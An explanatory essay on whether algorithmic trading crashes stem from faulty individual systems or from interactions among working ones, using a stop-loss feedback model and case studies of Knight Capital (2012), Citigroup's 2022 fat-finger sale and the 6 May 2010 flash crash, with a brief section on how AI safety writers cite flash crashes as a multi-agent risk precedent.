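# Did algorithmic trading crashes come from faulty systems or from the interaction of working ones?

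## How automated markets work, and two ways they can fail

In algorithmic trading, computer programs buy and sell financial assets, choosing the timing, price or size of each trade with little human involvement. It took hold in stock markets first and reached currency markets later. High-frequency traders are firms whose programs trade in fractions of a second and hold positions briefly. Bostrom reported in *Superintelligence* (2014), a book on the risks of advanced AI, that they accounted for more than half of the shares traded on US markets. The staff of the SEC, the US securities regulator, concluded in the *Staff Report on Algorithmic Trading in U.S. Capital Markets* (2020) that algorithmic trading had made markets work better in normal conditions, but that some types may worsen periods of unusual stress.

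The best-known form of such stress is the flash crash, a large price fall that mostly reverses within minutes or hours and has no news to explain its size. Automated markets have had many since 2010. Some trading losses came from one firm's faulty software or controls, but others arose while each program, as far as anyone could tell, was doing what its owner wanted. The difference affects the remedy, because better programs would prevent the first kind of loss but might not prevent the second.

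### The order book

For each asset, an exchange keeps an order book, a list of standing offers to buy or sell the asset at stated prices. A trader can add to the list by naming a price and waiting, or take from it by accepting the best available price at once. *A Deterministic Limit Order Book Simulator with Hawkes-Driven Order Flow* (2025) calls the first a limit order and the second a market order. The exchange matches a market order with the best-priced offer first and, among offers at the same price, with the oldest. Here is a small invented order book for one stock.

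| Price | Shares buyers want | Shares sellers offer |
|---|---|---|
| $100.02 | | 500 |
| $100.01 | | 200 |
| $99.99 | 200 | |
| $99.98 | 300 | |
| $99.97 | 500 | |
| $99.90 | 1,000 | |
| $99.80 | 2,000 | |

Someone now sells 600 shares with a market order. The sale uses up the 200 shares wanted at $99.99 and the 300 at $99.98, then takes 100 of the 500 at $99.97. The best remaining buy offer is $99.97, two cents lower than before, although nobody has learnt anything new about the company. This two-cent drop is the sale's price impact, which is how far the price moves for a given amount of net buying or selling. Buying pushes the price up in the same way. In an example from *On Simulation of Various Effects in Consolidated Order Book* (2014), a buyer who orders 70 units gets 68 at a price of 150,005 and the last two at 150,010.

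Liquidity is how much a trader can buy or sell at once without moving the price far. It depends on how many offers there are at each price, as *Statistical theory of the continuous double auction* shows with a model of randomly arriving orders. Suppose that half of every buy offer in the table disappears just before the sale. The first 500 of the same 600 shares now use up the offers at $99.99, $99.98 and $99.97, and the last 100 sell at $99.90. The price falls nine cents instead of two. Halving the liquidity more than quadrupled the price impact because the sale reached the gap in the list below $99.97. Offers can disappear this fast because exchanges let traders cancel them at any time before a match. *How to Evaluate Trading Strategies* (2019) identifies this freedom as a source of complicated behaviour in order books.

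### Who fills the book and who empties it

Many of the standing offers come from market makers, traders who keep both buy and sell offers in the order book and earn the difference in price. In the table, a market maker could buy at $99.99, sell at $100.01 and keep two cents a share. *FX execution algorithms and market functioning* (2020), a study of currency trading by a group of central bankers at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), describes that difference as payment for taking on risk. It also notes that market-making programs are typically designed to bring their overall position back to about zero. A market maker that has just bought from a long run of sellers therefore has good reason to reduce the price or size of its buy offers, or to withdraw them.

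High-frequency traders often act as market makers, and the way they trade makes the withdrawal quick. The course page *High-Frequency Trading* reproduces the SEC's 2010 list of their typical characteristics, which includes very fast programs, computers placed close to the exchange's own, many orders cancelled soon after they are sent, and a preference for ending the day with almost no position. Such a firm can be a large and dependable buyer for most of the year and still have no reason to hold stock through fifteen minutes of falling prices.

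Large investors such as pension funds use execution algorithms, programs that split one large order into many small ones, because selling a big holding all at once would use up the whole list of buy offers. In the BIS study's example, a $100m order becomes 100 orders of $1m each. Splitting gives other traders time to put new offers in the book, but the price could move against the investor in the meantime. The study describes this as a trilemma, in which a trader cannot minimise price impact, minimise exposure to market moves and be certain of finishing the trade all at once. It adds that as orders get smaller, a market's health depends less on the size of the order book at any moment and more on how quickly new offers replace the used ones.

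A fall in price can itself trigger two more kinds of selling. The first comes from stop-losses, which are instructions to sell automatically if the price falls to a set level. Investors use them to limit their losses. Suppose a stop-loss covers 600 shares and is set at $99.95. In the full order book, the first sale lowers the price only to $99.97, so the stop-loss isn't triggered. In the halved book, the price falls to $99.90 and triggers it. The stop-loss sells 400 shares to the remaining buyers at $99.90 and the other 200 at $99.80. The price has now fallen nineteen cents instead of two, which triggers any other stop-loss set between $99.90 and $99.80.

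Forced liquidation works similarly, except that the owner does not choose it. An exchange or lender sells a borrower's position when the collateral no longer covers the loan. For example, an investor might buy $100 of an asset with $20 of savings and $80 borrowed from a lender who requires the investor's stake to stay above a tenth of the asset's value. Once the asset is worth less than about $89, the stake is too small and the lender sells, whatever the investor expects the price to do next.

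Osler (2002), in *Stop-Loss Orders and Price Cascades in Currency Markets*, looked for evidence that stop-loss orders trigger one another. The records of one large bank, covering 9,655 orders worth more than $55 billion, showed that executed stop-loss sales cluster just below round numbers. Osler therefore used minute-by-minute exchange rates from 1996 to 1998 to compare how rates moved after crossing round numbers and after crossing arbitrary ones. The dollar-mark rate moved a further 0.061% on average in the fifteen minutes after crossing a round number, and 0.054% after crossing an arbitrary one. The difference was small, but the move after round numbers was larger in 51 of 58 ten-day periods.

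Osler also used take-profit orders as a comparison. These buy after a fall and sell after a rise, so they work against the price move and cannot trigger more orders of the same kind. Exchange rates responded more strongly and for longer to clusters of stop-losses, which fits the idea that one batch sometimes triggers the next. Osler quotes a Deutsche Bank note describing such a sequence on 7 March 2002, when the dollar fell through 130.50 yen and then 130, with a wave of stop-loss selling at each level. Osler does not claim that stop-losses explain most large currency moves, and concedes that statistics of this kind cannot prove cause. The exchange rates in the study predate the early 2000s, when execution algorithms began to appear in currency markets according to the BIS study, so the mechanism did not need those algorithms.

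### The feedback ratio

A simple calculation shows when this kind of selling dies out and when it does not. A fund sells $100m of an asset and the sale lowers the price by 1%. Other investors have spread their stop-losses evenly below the current price, so that each 1% fall triggers $60m of selling. The first fall therefore brings $60m of sales. These lower the price by a further 0.6%, which triggers $36m, which lowers it by 0.36% and triggers $21.6m. Each round is 0.6 times the size of the one before. That number is the feedback ratio, b, the automatic selling set off, on average, by each dollar of selling. It is the price impact multiplied by the amount of selling that waits below the price:

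b = (1% per $100m) × ($60m per 1%) = 0.6

While b is below 1 the rounds shrink, and they add up to a finite total:

total selling = first sale ÷ (1 − b) = $100m ÷ 0.4 = $250m

The price falls by 2.5%. The fund's own sale accounts for 1% and the stop-losses for the other 1.5%.

The total rises steeply as b approaches 1. If liquidity thins until a $100m sale moves the price by 1.5%, b becomes 0.9, total selling reaches $1 billion and the price falls by 15%. If price impact doubles to 2%, b becomes 1.2 and the formula no longer applies, because each round of selling is larger than the last. The fund's $100m triggers $120m, which triggers $144m, then about $173m. The selling stops only when new buyers arrive, the stop-losses run out, or the exchange imposes a trading pause, an automatic halt after a sharp price move. The runaway case has the same stop-losses and the same first sale as the mild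 one, and differs only in that market makers have withdrawn about half of their offers.

Real markets are less regular than this. Stop-losses cluster, so b can be low across most of a price range and jump above 1 just under a round number. Buyers also respond to falling prices. In the first example, if take-profit orders bought $40m for every 1% fall, net selling would drop to $20m, b to 0.2 and the total to $125m. Osler found that exchange rates respond more to such orders when liquidity is low, which is consistent with the formula. However, nobody can observe b directly during a crash.

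### Component faults, interaction effects and the replacement test

Every stop-loss in the example worked and was sensible for its owner, but together they turned a 1% fall into a 2.5% fall, or into one with no natural end. This is an interaction effect, an outcome that results from how several traders react to one another and that none of them intended. It can occur without a component fault, which is the failure of one program, control or person to act as intended. The US broker Knight Capital had a component fault in 2012, when it lost control of its own software.

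Safety engineers made much the same distinction long before anyone applied it to AI. In *A Systems-Theoretic Approach to Safety in Software-Intensive Systems*, Leveson uses the term "system accidents" for those that arise from interactions among components rather than from the failure of one of them. Leveson also told the trade magazine Control that accidents increasingly happen "even though nothing failed". The sociologist Charles Perrow's older theory of "normal accidents" is similar. But the stop-loss example requires no failure, while normal accidents, as Chin (2025) describes them in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, still involve minor failures that combine in unforeseen ways.

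To help sort actual crashes, we can ask whether each would still have happened if the suspect component had worked as its owner wished. We call this the replacement test. Suppose the fund had meant to sell $10m and a trader typed an extra zero. With b at 0.6, the correct order would have led to $25m of selling and a 0.25% fall, which few people would have noticed. Without the error there would have been no crash, so the test classifies this as a component fault, even though stop-losses accounted for more than half of the selling.

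If b is 1.2, the crash no longer depends on the error. The correct $10m order triggers $12m of stop-loss sales, which trigger another $14.4m, and by the thirteenth round the stop-losses are selling more than $100m at a time. The typing error only made the crash happen sooner, since any other modest sale would have started it. The two cases differ only in liquidity, so finding an error at the start of a crash doesn't establish whether the error was necessary. Testing that requires an estimate of how other traders would have behaved without the error, and the result is only as reliable as that estimate.

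### Three senses of competence

The test depends on the words "as its owner wished", which can mean more than one thing. A trading program may be called competent because it runs as written, with no bug or mistyped number, because it serves its owner's goal well, or, in a wider sense, because it allows for its effect on everyone else in the market.

Whether a crash can be blamed on "incompetent" programs depends on which of these senses is meant. Nothing in the stop-loss example was incompetent in the first sense. There is little to criticise in the second sense either, since an investor who cannot afford a large loss has good reason to sell early. But every stop-loss was incompetent in the third sense, because none took account of the selling it would set off.

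A program can also work in one of the first two senses but not the other. Bostrom describes professionals giving a program an instruction based on a normally sound assumption, such as that heavy trading volume means high liquidity. The program keeps following the instruction after the assumption becomes false, so it runs as written but serves its owner badly. Whether this counts as a component fault depends on what kind of program would replace it. One that followed the same instruction without error would change nothing, while one that could take the instruction's purpose into account might have slowed down or stopped.

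Improving each trader in the second sense does not guarantee improvement in the third. Suppose the $60m of stop-loss selling per 1% fall comes from 600 investors selling $100,000 each. If one of them holds on for the good of the market, b goes from 0.6 to 0.599 and the final fall shrinks by about six thousandths of a percentage point. That investor still suffers almost the whole fall, so a better program for them would sell, perhaps even sooner.

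More skill could still help in another way. If a trader recognised that a fall came from stop-losses and would soon reverse, they could profit by buying, which would lower b. Osler points out that such buying would cut a cascade short if the buyers had unlimited money and everyone knew where the stop-losses were. In practice, only the people who placed the orders and their bank know where they are. Other traders may take the selling as a sign that somebody has bad news, and sell too. Whether more capable traders calm a market therefore depends on their information and money as well as their reasoning.

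### Flash crashes in AI safety arguments

Writers on AI safety care about these crashes because they are a real case of autonomous programs together causing harm faster than humans could act. Bostrom took the US crash of 6 May 2010 as a reminder that "interactions between individually simple components" can have complicated and unexpected effects, though he called the story a digression and the threat "fundamentally different" from that of superintelligent machines. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, call it "one of the best-known historical examples" of destabilising dynamics among autonomous agents and describe "an unexpected feedback loop", but they add that, according to later studies, high-frequency programs contributed to the crash without causing it. Chin sees a "historical precedent" for a gradual loss of human control over AI. A commentary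 in OODA Loop, *Artificial Intelligence Isn't a Threat Yet* (2015), instead attributed flash crashes to minor software bugs. Faults in individual programs should become rarer as systems improve, but interaction effects need not, and Hammond and colleagues warn that work on the safety of single agents will not necessarily address risks that arise between them. They add that the danger could grow if a handful of AI models came to make the decisions for a vast number of seemingly different traders, because many of those traders could then try to sell at the same moment.

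## Errors inside one firm: Knight Capital in 2012 and Citigroup in 2022

Component faults are easiest to identify when a firm sends orders that nobody there intended. Knight Capital did this for 45 minutes on 1 August 2012 and lost more than $460m. Citigroup did it for 14 minutes on 2 May 2022 and lost only $48m, but share prices fell across much of Europe while its orders were being executed. Regulators traced each error from the first mistake to the last trade.

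### Knight Capital's retired code

Knight accounted for about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares in 2011 and 2012. The main public account of its failure is the SEC's settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), which Knight agreed to without admitting or denying the findings.

The fault was in SMARS, a router that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent those to exchanges. SMARS still contained a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. Power Peg used a counter to track how much of an order had been filled. If a customer wanted 1,000 shares and the router bought 100 at a time, the counter added up the purchases so that the router would stop after the tenth. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to an earlier point in the code and did not retest Power Peg. From then on, Power Peg would keep trading after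 a customer's order was complete if anything activated it.

In July 2012 Knight was preparing its router, SMARS, for a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors' orders, due to start on 1 August. Knight intended its new code to replace Power Peg and reused the order marker that had once activated Power Peg. From 27 July staff installed the new code on the router's eight servers in stages, but a technician missed one. Knight had no written procedure requiring a second person to check the installation, and nobody noticed the mistake. The marker now activated the new code on seven servers and Power Peg on the eighth.

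At about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system began sending a group of Knight staff emails that mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 of them before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, staff did not generally read them when they arrived, and nobody acted on them.

Power Peg then handled 212 customer orders and sent millions of orders to fill them. In about 45 minutes Knight made over 4 million trades in 154 stocks, or roughly 19,000 for each customer order, totaling more than 397 million shares. Another part of Knight's system had recorded that the customers' orders were complete, but it did not pass this to SMARS.

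Senior staff saw a large position building up at the open in an account for trades that Knight's systems could not match to a customer's order. The account held positions from several sources, so staff could not quickly tell where this one came from. SMARS went on trading while the technology team searched for the fault. In one attempted repair, Knight removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working properly. That code had kept Power Peg switched off on those servers, so after its removal, further customer orders activated Power Peg there too.

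By the time the orders stopped, Knight had bought $3.5bn of unwanted shares in 80 stocks and sold $3.15bn of shares it did not own in the other 74. It lost more than $460m on these positions, about 7% of their combined value. The loss nearly put the firm out of business, according to WatersTechnology's *Risk Management a Challenge When Algos Go Rogue*. Its parent company merged with the trading firm GETCO the following July.

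### The Market Access Rule

A broker with a direct connection to an exchange can send orders faster than any person can check them. In November 2010, six months after the US flash crash, the SEC adopted the Market Access Rule, which requires such brokers to check orders automatically before sending them. Trading pauses and price bands such as Limit Up-Limit Down act later, at the exchange, once a price has moved.

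The rule requires a broker's controls to block orders that would take a customer or the broker past a preset credit or capital limit. They must also block orders that look erroneous because of their price or size, or because they duplicate others. The broker must keep a written description of these controls and review them regularly, and its chief executive must certify them every year.

Knight checked for erroneous orders before they reached its router, SMARS, but did not compare the orders leaving SMARS with those entering it. That comparison would have shown thousands going out for each one that came in. A cap on prices did not cover orders that arrived before the market opened and were bound for the opening auction, as the 212 orders were. The account where the position built up had a $2m limit, but Knight had not connected it to anything that could stop an order. Its main monitoring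 tool displayed positions only after the trades had happened. The tool did not show limits or generate alerts, and it ran late when trading was heavy.

Knight also had no procedure for halting SMARS when it malfunctioned, and no guidance for staff on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market. Many firms now have a kill switch that cancels all of their waiting orders at once. One of Knight's trading groups already had a similar control, which automatically shut down certain strategies when their losses passed a limit.

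The SEC concluded that a simple double-check of the installation could have prevented the event. It fined Knight $12m, in what an SEC press release (2013) called its first enforcement action under the rule. Knight had reviewed its controls when the rule took effect, but mainly by listing the existing ones and confirming that they worked. It also had a warning in October 2011, when one of its market-making desks kept generating quotes from test data on the Monday morning after a weekend test and lost nearly $7.5m. Knight changed that system without asking whether others could also send erroneous orders.

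### Citigroup's basket

Citigroup's error began with a single typed number. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which oversees conduct in UK financial markets, reconstructed the error, as did the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises the soundness of banks and large investment firms. According to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024), a trader in London wanted to sell a $58m basket of European shares that matched an index, to offset part of the risk from a client's trade. One tool for building such baskets was unavailable that morning, so the trader typed the order directly into the desk's order-entry system.

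That system accepted either a dollar value or a number of units of the index. The trader entered 58 million in the units field. Each unit was worth more than $7,600, so the basket came to $444bn. It contained sell orders for 349 stocks in 13 countries.

The trader checked the total using a field that multiplied the number of units by the index price. But the price feed was down and the system had substituted −1 for the price, so the field displayed −58,000,000. This looked right to someone expecting to sell $58m. Other fields on the screen displayed the true value.

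At 08:56 a pop-up listed 711 warnings, with only the first 18 visible without scrolling. Some came from hard blocks, which reject an order, but most came from soft blocks, which a trader can override. One soft block applied to any basket worth more than $100m. It worked, but its warning could not show the total because market data was missing, and according to the PRA's *Final Notice* (2024) the warning was at the bottom of the list. The trader overrode all the soft blocks without scrolling down. A final confirmation box then showed a total of about $196bn, and the trader clicked OK.

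The FCA followed the basket through the bank's systems.

| Stage | Orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Basket as the trader entered it | 349 | $444bn |
| Hard blocks rejected | 58 | $248bn |
| Trading system refused | 7 | $7bn |
| Execution algorithm received | 284 | $189bn |
| Controls suspended during trading | 242 | $163bn |
| Still free to trade | 42 | $24.6bn |
| Sold before cancellation | parts of 283 | $1.4bn |

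Citigroup sold less than half of one per cent of the basket, partly because of the blocks and suspensions and partly because the execution algorithm spread each order over the rest of the day and sent only small slices at first. One control, which suspended an order if the stock's price had moved by a set percentage since the order arrived, could have caught more. But Citigroup had raised that percentage from 5% to 15% during the market turmoil of March 2020 and never reviewed it, so the control suspended only eight orders.

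The trader discovered the mistake at 09:07, while looking at the desk's positions to check a colleague's booking, and managed to cancel the orders at 09:10:30 after several attempts. None of the monitoring staff had warned the trader. The usual monitoring team was on leave, and the desk covering for it did not escalate 284 alerts about unusually large orders, which all arrived within six seconds. Its staff were busy answering clients' questions about the falling market, and telephoning other desks at the bank and reading newswires to find the cause. A second team's software filtered out 226 of 234 alerts about suspended orders. That team emailed the covering desk at 09:31, twenty minutes after the cancellation, and followed up four hours later.

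The most important missing control was a hard block on the total value of a basket. Citigroup's equivalent desk in New York had used one since May 2013, but the bank had never introduced it in Europe. The FCA found that this block would have cancelled the entire order. A hard block on orders above 95% of a stock's average daily trading would have done the same, but Citigroup, which applied it to orders going directly to exchanges, did not apply it to those going through its execution algorithms.

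Within five minutes of the first sale, an index of European shares outside the UK had fallen just over 4% below its previous close. Nordic indices fell further, by about 6.5% in Denmark, 7% in Finland and 8% in Sweden, according to Finextra's *Nasdaq Helsinki fines Citigroup for fat finger incident*, which summarises a ruling by the Helsinki exchange's disciplinary committee. Prices returned to roughly their earlier levels after about seven minutes. The Stockholm exchange let the trades stand, as investingLive's *Citi acknowledged that one of its trading desks was behind a flash* (2022) reported, so anyone who had sold near the bottom, by choice or through a stop-loss, bore the loss.

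The FCA fined Citigroup £27.8m and the PRA fined it £33.9m, both after a 30% discount for settling. Germany's regulator fined the bank almost €13m. The regulator held the bank's European arm responsible for its own controls even though that arm had outsourced the monitoring of its algorithms to London, according to Markets Media's *German regulator fines Citi for fat finger trades* (2024). The Stockholm and Helsinki exchanges imposed smaller fines of SEK 6m and €350,000.

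### Applying the replacement test

Knight's loss came from a component fault. The test gives an unusually clear answer here because the seven servers with the new code received the same kind of orders as the eighth on the same morning, and processed them correctly until Knight removed the code. If the eighth server had also had the new code, there would have been no unwanted trades.

Citigroup's crash also came from a component fault, though showing this requires an estimate. The correct order was for $58m, about a twenty-fourth of what the bank actually sold, and the algorithm would have spread it over the rest of the day instead of 14 minutes. Even with a feedback ratio of 0.9, $58m of sales would have led to a total of only $580m, well under half of Citigroup's erroneous sales. Only a ratio above 1 would change the result, and ordinary trading would then probably have started a crash before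 the trader entered the order.

A hard block like New York's on the European desk would also have stopped the trader's mistaken order before any of it reached the market. The crash required both the trader's error and the missing block, so regulators could accept that one person's slip was the immediate cause and still punish the bank. The Helsinki committee called the slip a "quite easily recurring manual error", which a bank's controls should be able to catch.

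### Why Citigroup's smaller error moved whole indices

Knight's unwanted positions came to $6.65bn, nearly five times the value of what Citigroup sold. The SEC found 75 stocks in which Knight did more than a fifth of the trading and contributed to price moves of over 5%. In 37 of these, the price moved by more than 10% and Knight did over half of the trading.

Knight bought some stocks and sold others. Its purchases exceeded its sales by only about $350m, or $8m a minute, so its effects on a broad index would largely have cancelled out. Citigroup sold nearly everything in an index at once, at an average of $100m a minute. Citigroup's mistake also came on a UK public holiday. Cyprus Mail's *Brief crash hits European stocks in holiday thinned trading* (2022) noted that the closure of London's markets had reduced trading volumes, which probably increased the price impact of each sale.

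The execution algorithm may have made this worse. The PRA explains that algorithms of this type size their slices according to how much of a stock has usually traded at that time of day. Usual volume is an overestimate on a holiday, so a slice that the market could easily absorb on a normal Monday would have been a larger share of the offers available on 2 May. The FCA found that the algorithm performed as Citigroup expected, so it was competent in the first sense, that it ran as written. It did not serve its owner's goal well, because it did not flag an instruction to sell $189bn of shares in one day.

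The reactions of other traders are harder to measure. Bloomberg's *Citi's Painful Flash Crash Highlights Risks From Algo Trades* quotes John Plassard, a director at the Swiss bank Mirabaud, who blamed "all the algorithms and stops that were triggered" more than the mistake itself. The timing gives his view some support. Citigroup's algorithm began at 08:56:40 and was still selling at 09:07, yet Nordic prices had apparently recovered by about 09:05. If Citigroup's sales alone had held prices down, prices should have stayed low until the cancellation. Other traders probably withdrew their offers to buy or sold as well, and then came back. The evidence is not conclusive, because the bank's controls were suspending orders throughout and its own selling may have slowed.

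Other traders had little information. A vice president at Denmark's Jyske Bank saw no news to explain the fall and told reporters it was starting to "smell of something more technical". Even Citigroup's monitoring staff were looking for an outside explanation, so a market maker at another firm had little chance of telling a typing error from bad news about European companies.

If b was 0.5, for example, Citigroup's $1.4bn of sales would have set off another $1.4bn of selling, and the bank's own sales would account for half the fall. So a component fault could have started the crash, and an interaction effect could have caused much of the fall. The FCA describes the sales as "coinciding with" the fall in the indices, which is consistent with this explanation. The Helsinki committee went further and attributed the whole event to Citigroup.

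### Plain failures or normal accidents?

Regulators treated both cases as failures of ordinary discipline. Their strongest evidence is that the missing safeguards were simple and each firm already used something similar elsewhere. Citigroup had also received warnings. In August 2020 its internal auditors reported that nobody in the region was monitoring how traders overrode soft blocks in the same order-entry system, and that erroneous orders could disrupt the market as a result. The same month, the PRA wrote to firms across the industry about the importance of automatic blocks on large trades. In March 2021 Citigroup delivered a self-assessment that identified weaknesses on all 11 issues in the letter and listed 59 corrective actions.

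Charles Perrow's theory of normal accidents suggests a less reassuring interpretation. Perrow studied industries such as nuclear power and argued that serious accidents are almost inevitable in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled, whatever safety measures their operators add. Complexity lets parts affect one another in ways nobody expects, and tight coupling lets a problem in one part reach the next before anyone can intervene. Such accidents are "normal" because they follow from the system's design, as Psych Safety's *Normal Accidents* explains, but they may still be rare. *Systemic Failures and Organizational Risk Management in Algorithmic Trading* (Min and Borch, 2022) draws on 189 interviews with market participants and fieldwork at a trading firm to argue that automated markets have both features.

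*From latent risk to market collapse* applies to flash crashes the "Swiss cheese" model, in which an accident occurs when the holes in several layers of defence line up. Much of the detail at both firms fits this model. At Knight, moving the counter, reusing the marker and missing a server were each harmless alone. At Citigroup, a missing tool, a missing data feed and a holiday rota coincided with a typing error, and the default price of −1 happened to produce the number the trader expected.

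An earlier incident at Citigroup is an even better example. In January 2021 the bank switched off a check in one system because another system already performed it. Because of a software bug, this also switched off several other controls, including one against duplicate orders. In May the bank's router began generating orders in a single stock at about 600 a second, and produced 1,066,493 before staff stopped it. An exchange spotted the problem, which Citigroup's monitoring software had missed because the bug had disabled the control that would have raised the alarm.

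The two views lead to different precautions. Daniel Hawke, who headed the SEC's market abuse unit at the time of the Knight settlement, advised brokers to examine each component and ask what would happen if it malfunctioned. That might well have saved Knight. But an outside reviewer, whom the PRA required Citigroup to appoint, found that the bank tested its systems one at a time and never tested how a trade flowed through several of them. Leveson's work in safety engineering supports the reviewer's concern. Leveson has said that "Safety and reliability are different properties" (quoted in a blog post by Wladawsky-Berger, 2012), and Citigroup's execution algorithm worked reliably while selling the wrong basket. The economist John Kay argues that designing finance for zero failure is impractical, and recommends simpler systems with looser coupling, so that each part can absorb a loss.

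Perrow's theory explains why a large bank will always have some gap in its controls, but it is less good at explaining why this gap stayed open for nine years after New York had closed it. Perrow's own book allows for both explanations, since it criticises management error and incompetence at length, as Collins points out in *Charles Perrow's Normal Accidents*. Min and Borch also think that trading firms could reduce some of the risk by borrowing methods from organisations that run dangerous technology with few accidents. The regulators have the better case for these two events, because one ordinary control would have stopped each of them, even if it would not have stopped the next unforeseen combination.

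The disagreement does not change the result of the replacement test. However complicated the internal causes, Knight and Citigroup each acted in the market as a single trader sending orders the firm did not want. Better software installation or better checks for implausible orders could have prevented either event, even if other traders had behaved the same way.

### Whether such errors have become rarer

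Citigroup changed its controls within two weeks. It introduced a hard block on baskets above $4bn, cut the limit for each stock in a basket from $2bn to $250m and returned the price control to 5%. A trader could still enter a basket almost 70 times the intended size, but it would be about a fiftieth as large as the one that reached the algorithm in 2022. The PRA's outside reviewer agreed that the bank had acted to prevent a similar incident, but found broader weaknesses. Citigroup told the PRA it intended to fix its remaining problems by the end of 2025.

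Stronger controls at one bank do not establish a trend across the industry, and enforcement cases are a poor guide to one because they are late and selective. The SEC took 14 months to settle with Knight and the UK regulators took two years to settle with Citigroup, so errors from 2025 and 2026 may not appear in published cases for some time. The PRA described Citigroup's flood of a million orders only in 2024, three years after it happened, as background to its fine for the 2022 crash. Regulators also tend to publish errors that move prices or cost a great deal, while the errors that a hard block stops are not made public. Measuring progress would require counting erroneous orders, including those that controls stopped, as a share of all the orders that firms send.

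## 6 May 2010: the sequence of events

Unlike Citigroup's unintended order that moved European markets in 2022, the large order in the US flash crash of 6 May 2010 was deliberate, and the program that carried it out followed its instructions. Shortly after 2:40 p.m. in New York, US share indices fell more than 5% in about five minutes, then regained about as much in the next ten. Hundreds of individual stocks and funds fell much further, some to a cent.

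The main official account is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*, a joint report that the staffs of the SEC and the CFTC, the US futures regulator, completed on 30 September 2010. It describes two separate losses of liquidity, first in futures on the S&P 500 share index and then in individual shares, mostly after futures prices had started to recover.

### A nervous market

Share prices had been falling since the morning because investors were worried about European government debt. According to the CFTC and SEC's *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), the cost of insuring against a Greek default rose 11% that day. The euro began to fall sharply soon after 1 p.m. By 2:30 p.m. the VIX, an index of how much investors expect share prices to move, was 22.5% above its opening level. The agencies' staffs described trading up to about 2:40 p.m.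 as a significant but "not extraordinary" down day.

Less visibly, offers to buy were dwindling in the market for the E-Mini, a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500. Investors use it to bet on the whole market, or to protect themselves against a fall, without trading 500 separate stocks. Each contract was worth about $55,000. Gregg Berman, an SEC official who worked on the investigation, said in an October speech, *Market Participants and the May 6 Flash Crash* (2010), that buyers' standing offers added up to about 100,000 contracts at the start of the day but fewer than 50,000 by mid-afternoon.

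Offers within about 0.1% of the current price had stayed steady throughout, as had the gap between the best buy and sell prices. A trader who looked only at the top of the order book would have seen a normal market. The missing offers were further down the book, where only a large sale would reach them.

### The sell program

At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1bn, to protect shares it owned against a further fall. The joint report did not name the company, but Posner's *SEC/CFTC Report on Market Crash* noted that the New York Times had identified it as Waddell & Reed. No other trader had changed its E-Mini position by as much in a single day that year.

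The company used an execution algorithm that aimed to sell 9% of the volume traded over the previous minute, "without regard to price or time". Andrei Kirilenko of the CFTC clarified that phrase at the CFTC and SEC's *Joint Advisory Committee Meeting on Emerging Regulatory Issues* (2010), a public hearing that November. He said the algorithm did use current prices to set each small order, but the company had not given it a price at which to stop or a minimum time over which to spread the sale.

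The sale finished in about 20 minutes. When the same company made a similar sale within the previous year, the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours. It had then combined manual trading with several algorithms that considered price and time as well as volume.

Tying sales to volume is usually sensible, because heavy trading tends to mean there are many buyers. But volume counts every trade, and one contract can change hands many times before it reaches an investor who wants to keep it. Suppose other investors trade 10,000 contracts a minute among themselves, so the program starts by selling 900 a minute. If the buyers keep those contracts, the sales add only 900 to the volume, and the program settles at about 990 a minute.

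Now suppose that high-frequency traders buy the contracts and pass each one on, so that it trades six times in all. Each contract the program sells then adds six trades to the volume, and 9% of six is 0.54. In other words, each sale leads to another 0.54 of a sale in the next minute. This is a feedback ratio, and the same formula as before gives the pace at which the program settles:

pace = 900 ÷ (1 − 0.54) ≈ 1,960 contracts a minute

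The program now sells about twice as fast, although no new investor has arrived to buy. If each contract trades ten times, the ratio is 0.9 and the pace is 9,000 a minute. If each trades twelve times, the ratio is above 1 and the program keeps accelerating until it has sold everything. Only a falling price triggers stop-losses, but this loop would work even if the price stayed the same. The loop cannot add to the original order of 75,000 contracts, but it compresses those sales into less time, which leaves less time for new buyers to arrive.

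### The fall in futures

High-frequency traders and other short-term traders probably bought many of the first contracts that the program sold. The high-frequency firms together accumulated about 3,300 contracts, close to the most they usually held. Between 2:41 and 2:44 p.m. they reduced this holding by about 2,000 contracts, and in doing so traded nearly 140,000, many of them bought and quickly resold. The rising volume made the program sell faster, even though longer-term buyers had arguably not yet absorbed what it had already sold.

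Arbitrageurs, who profit from price gaps between related assets, also bought E-Minis. They offset the risk by selling equivalent amounts of shares or exchange-traded funds (ETFs), which trade on an exchange like a single stock. This kept prices in the two markets close, so the fall in futures spread to shares. Both the E-Mini and the largest S&P 500 ETF lost about 3% in these four minutes.

From 2:32 to 2:45 p.m., longer-term sellers as a group sold more than 80,000 contracts, of which the fund company's program sold about 35,000. Longer-term buyers bought about 50,000, roughly ten times as much as they had bought in the same minutes of the previous three days. That left a gap of 30,000 contracts, far more than high-frequency firms would hold.

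Offers to buy had dropped to 15,000 contracts by 2:40 p.m., according to Berman, and fell to about 1,000 over the next four minutes. In the 14 seconds from 2:45:13, high-frequency traders traded over 27,000 contracts, about half of all E-Mini trading, but bought only about 200 more than they sold. The investigators called this "hot-potato" volume because the firms were passing the same contracts back and forth. The remaining offers to buy came to $58m, less than 1% of the morning's level, and the price fell another 1.7%.

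At a 9% target, 27,000 contracts of extra volume would have required selling about 2,400 more contracts in the following minute. The buy orders left in the order book could have absorbed fewer than half of them.

At 2:45:28 p.m., an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, which runs the E-Mini market, halted trading for five seconds. The safeguard was triggered when the latest price would set off a series of stop-losses large enough to move the price by more than six index points, or about half a per cent. During the pause, some of the selling pressure eased and more buyers appeared. When trading resumed, the price steadied, and the E-Mini climbed from its low of 1,056 to 1,118 by 2:53.

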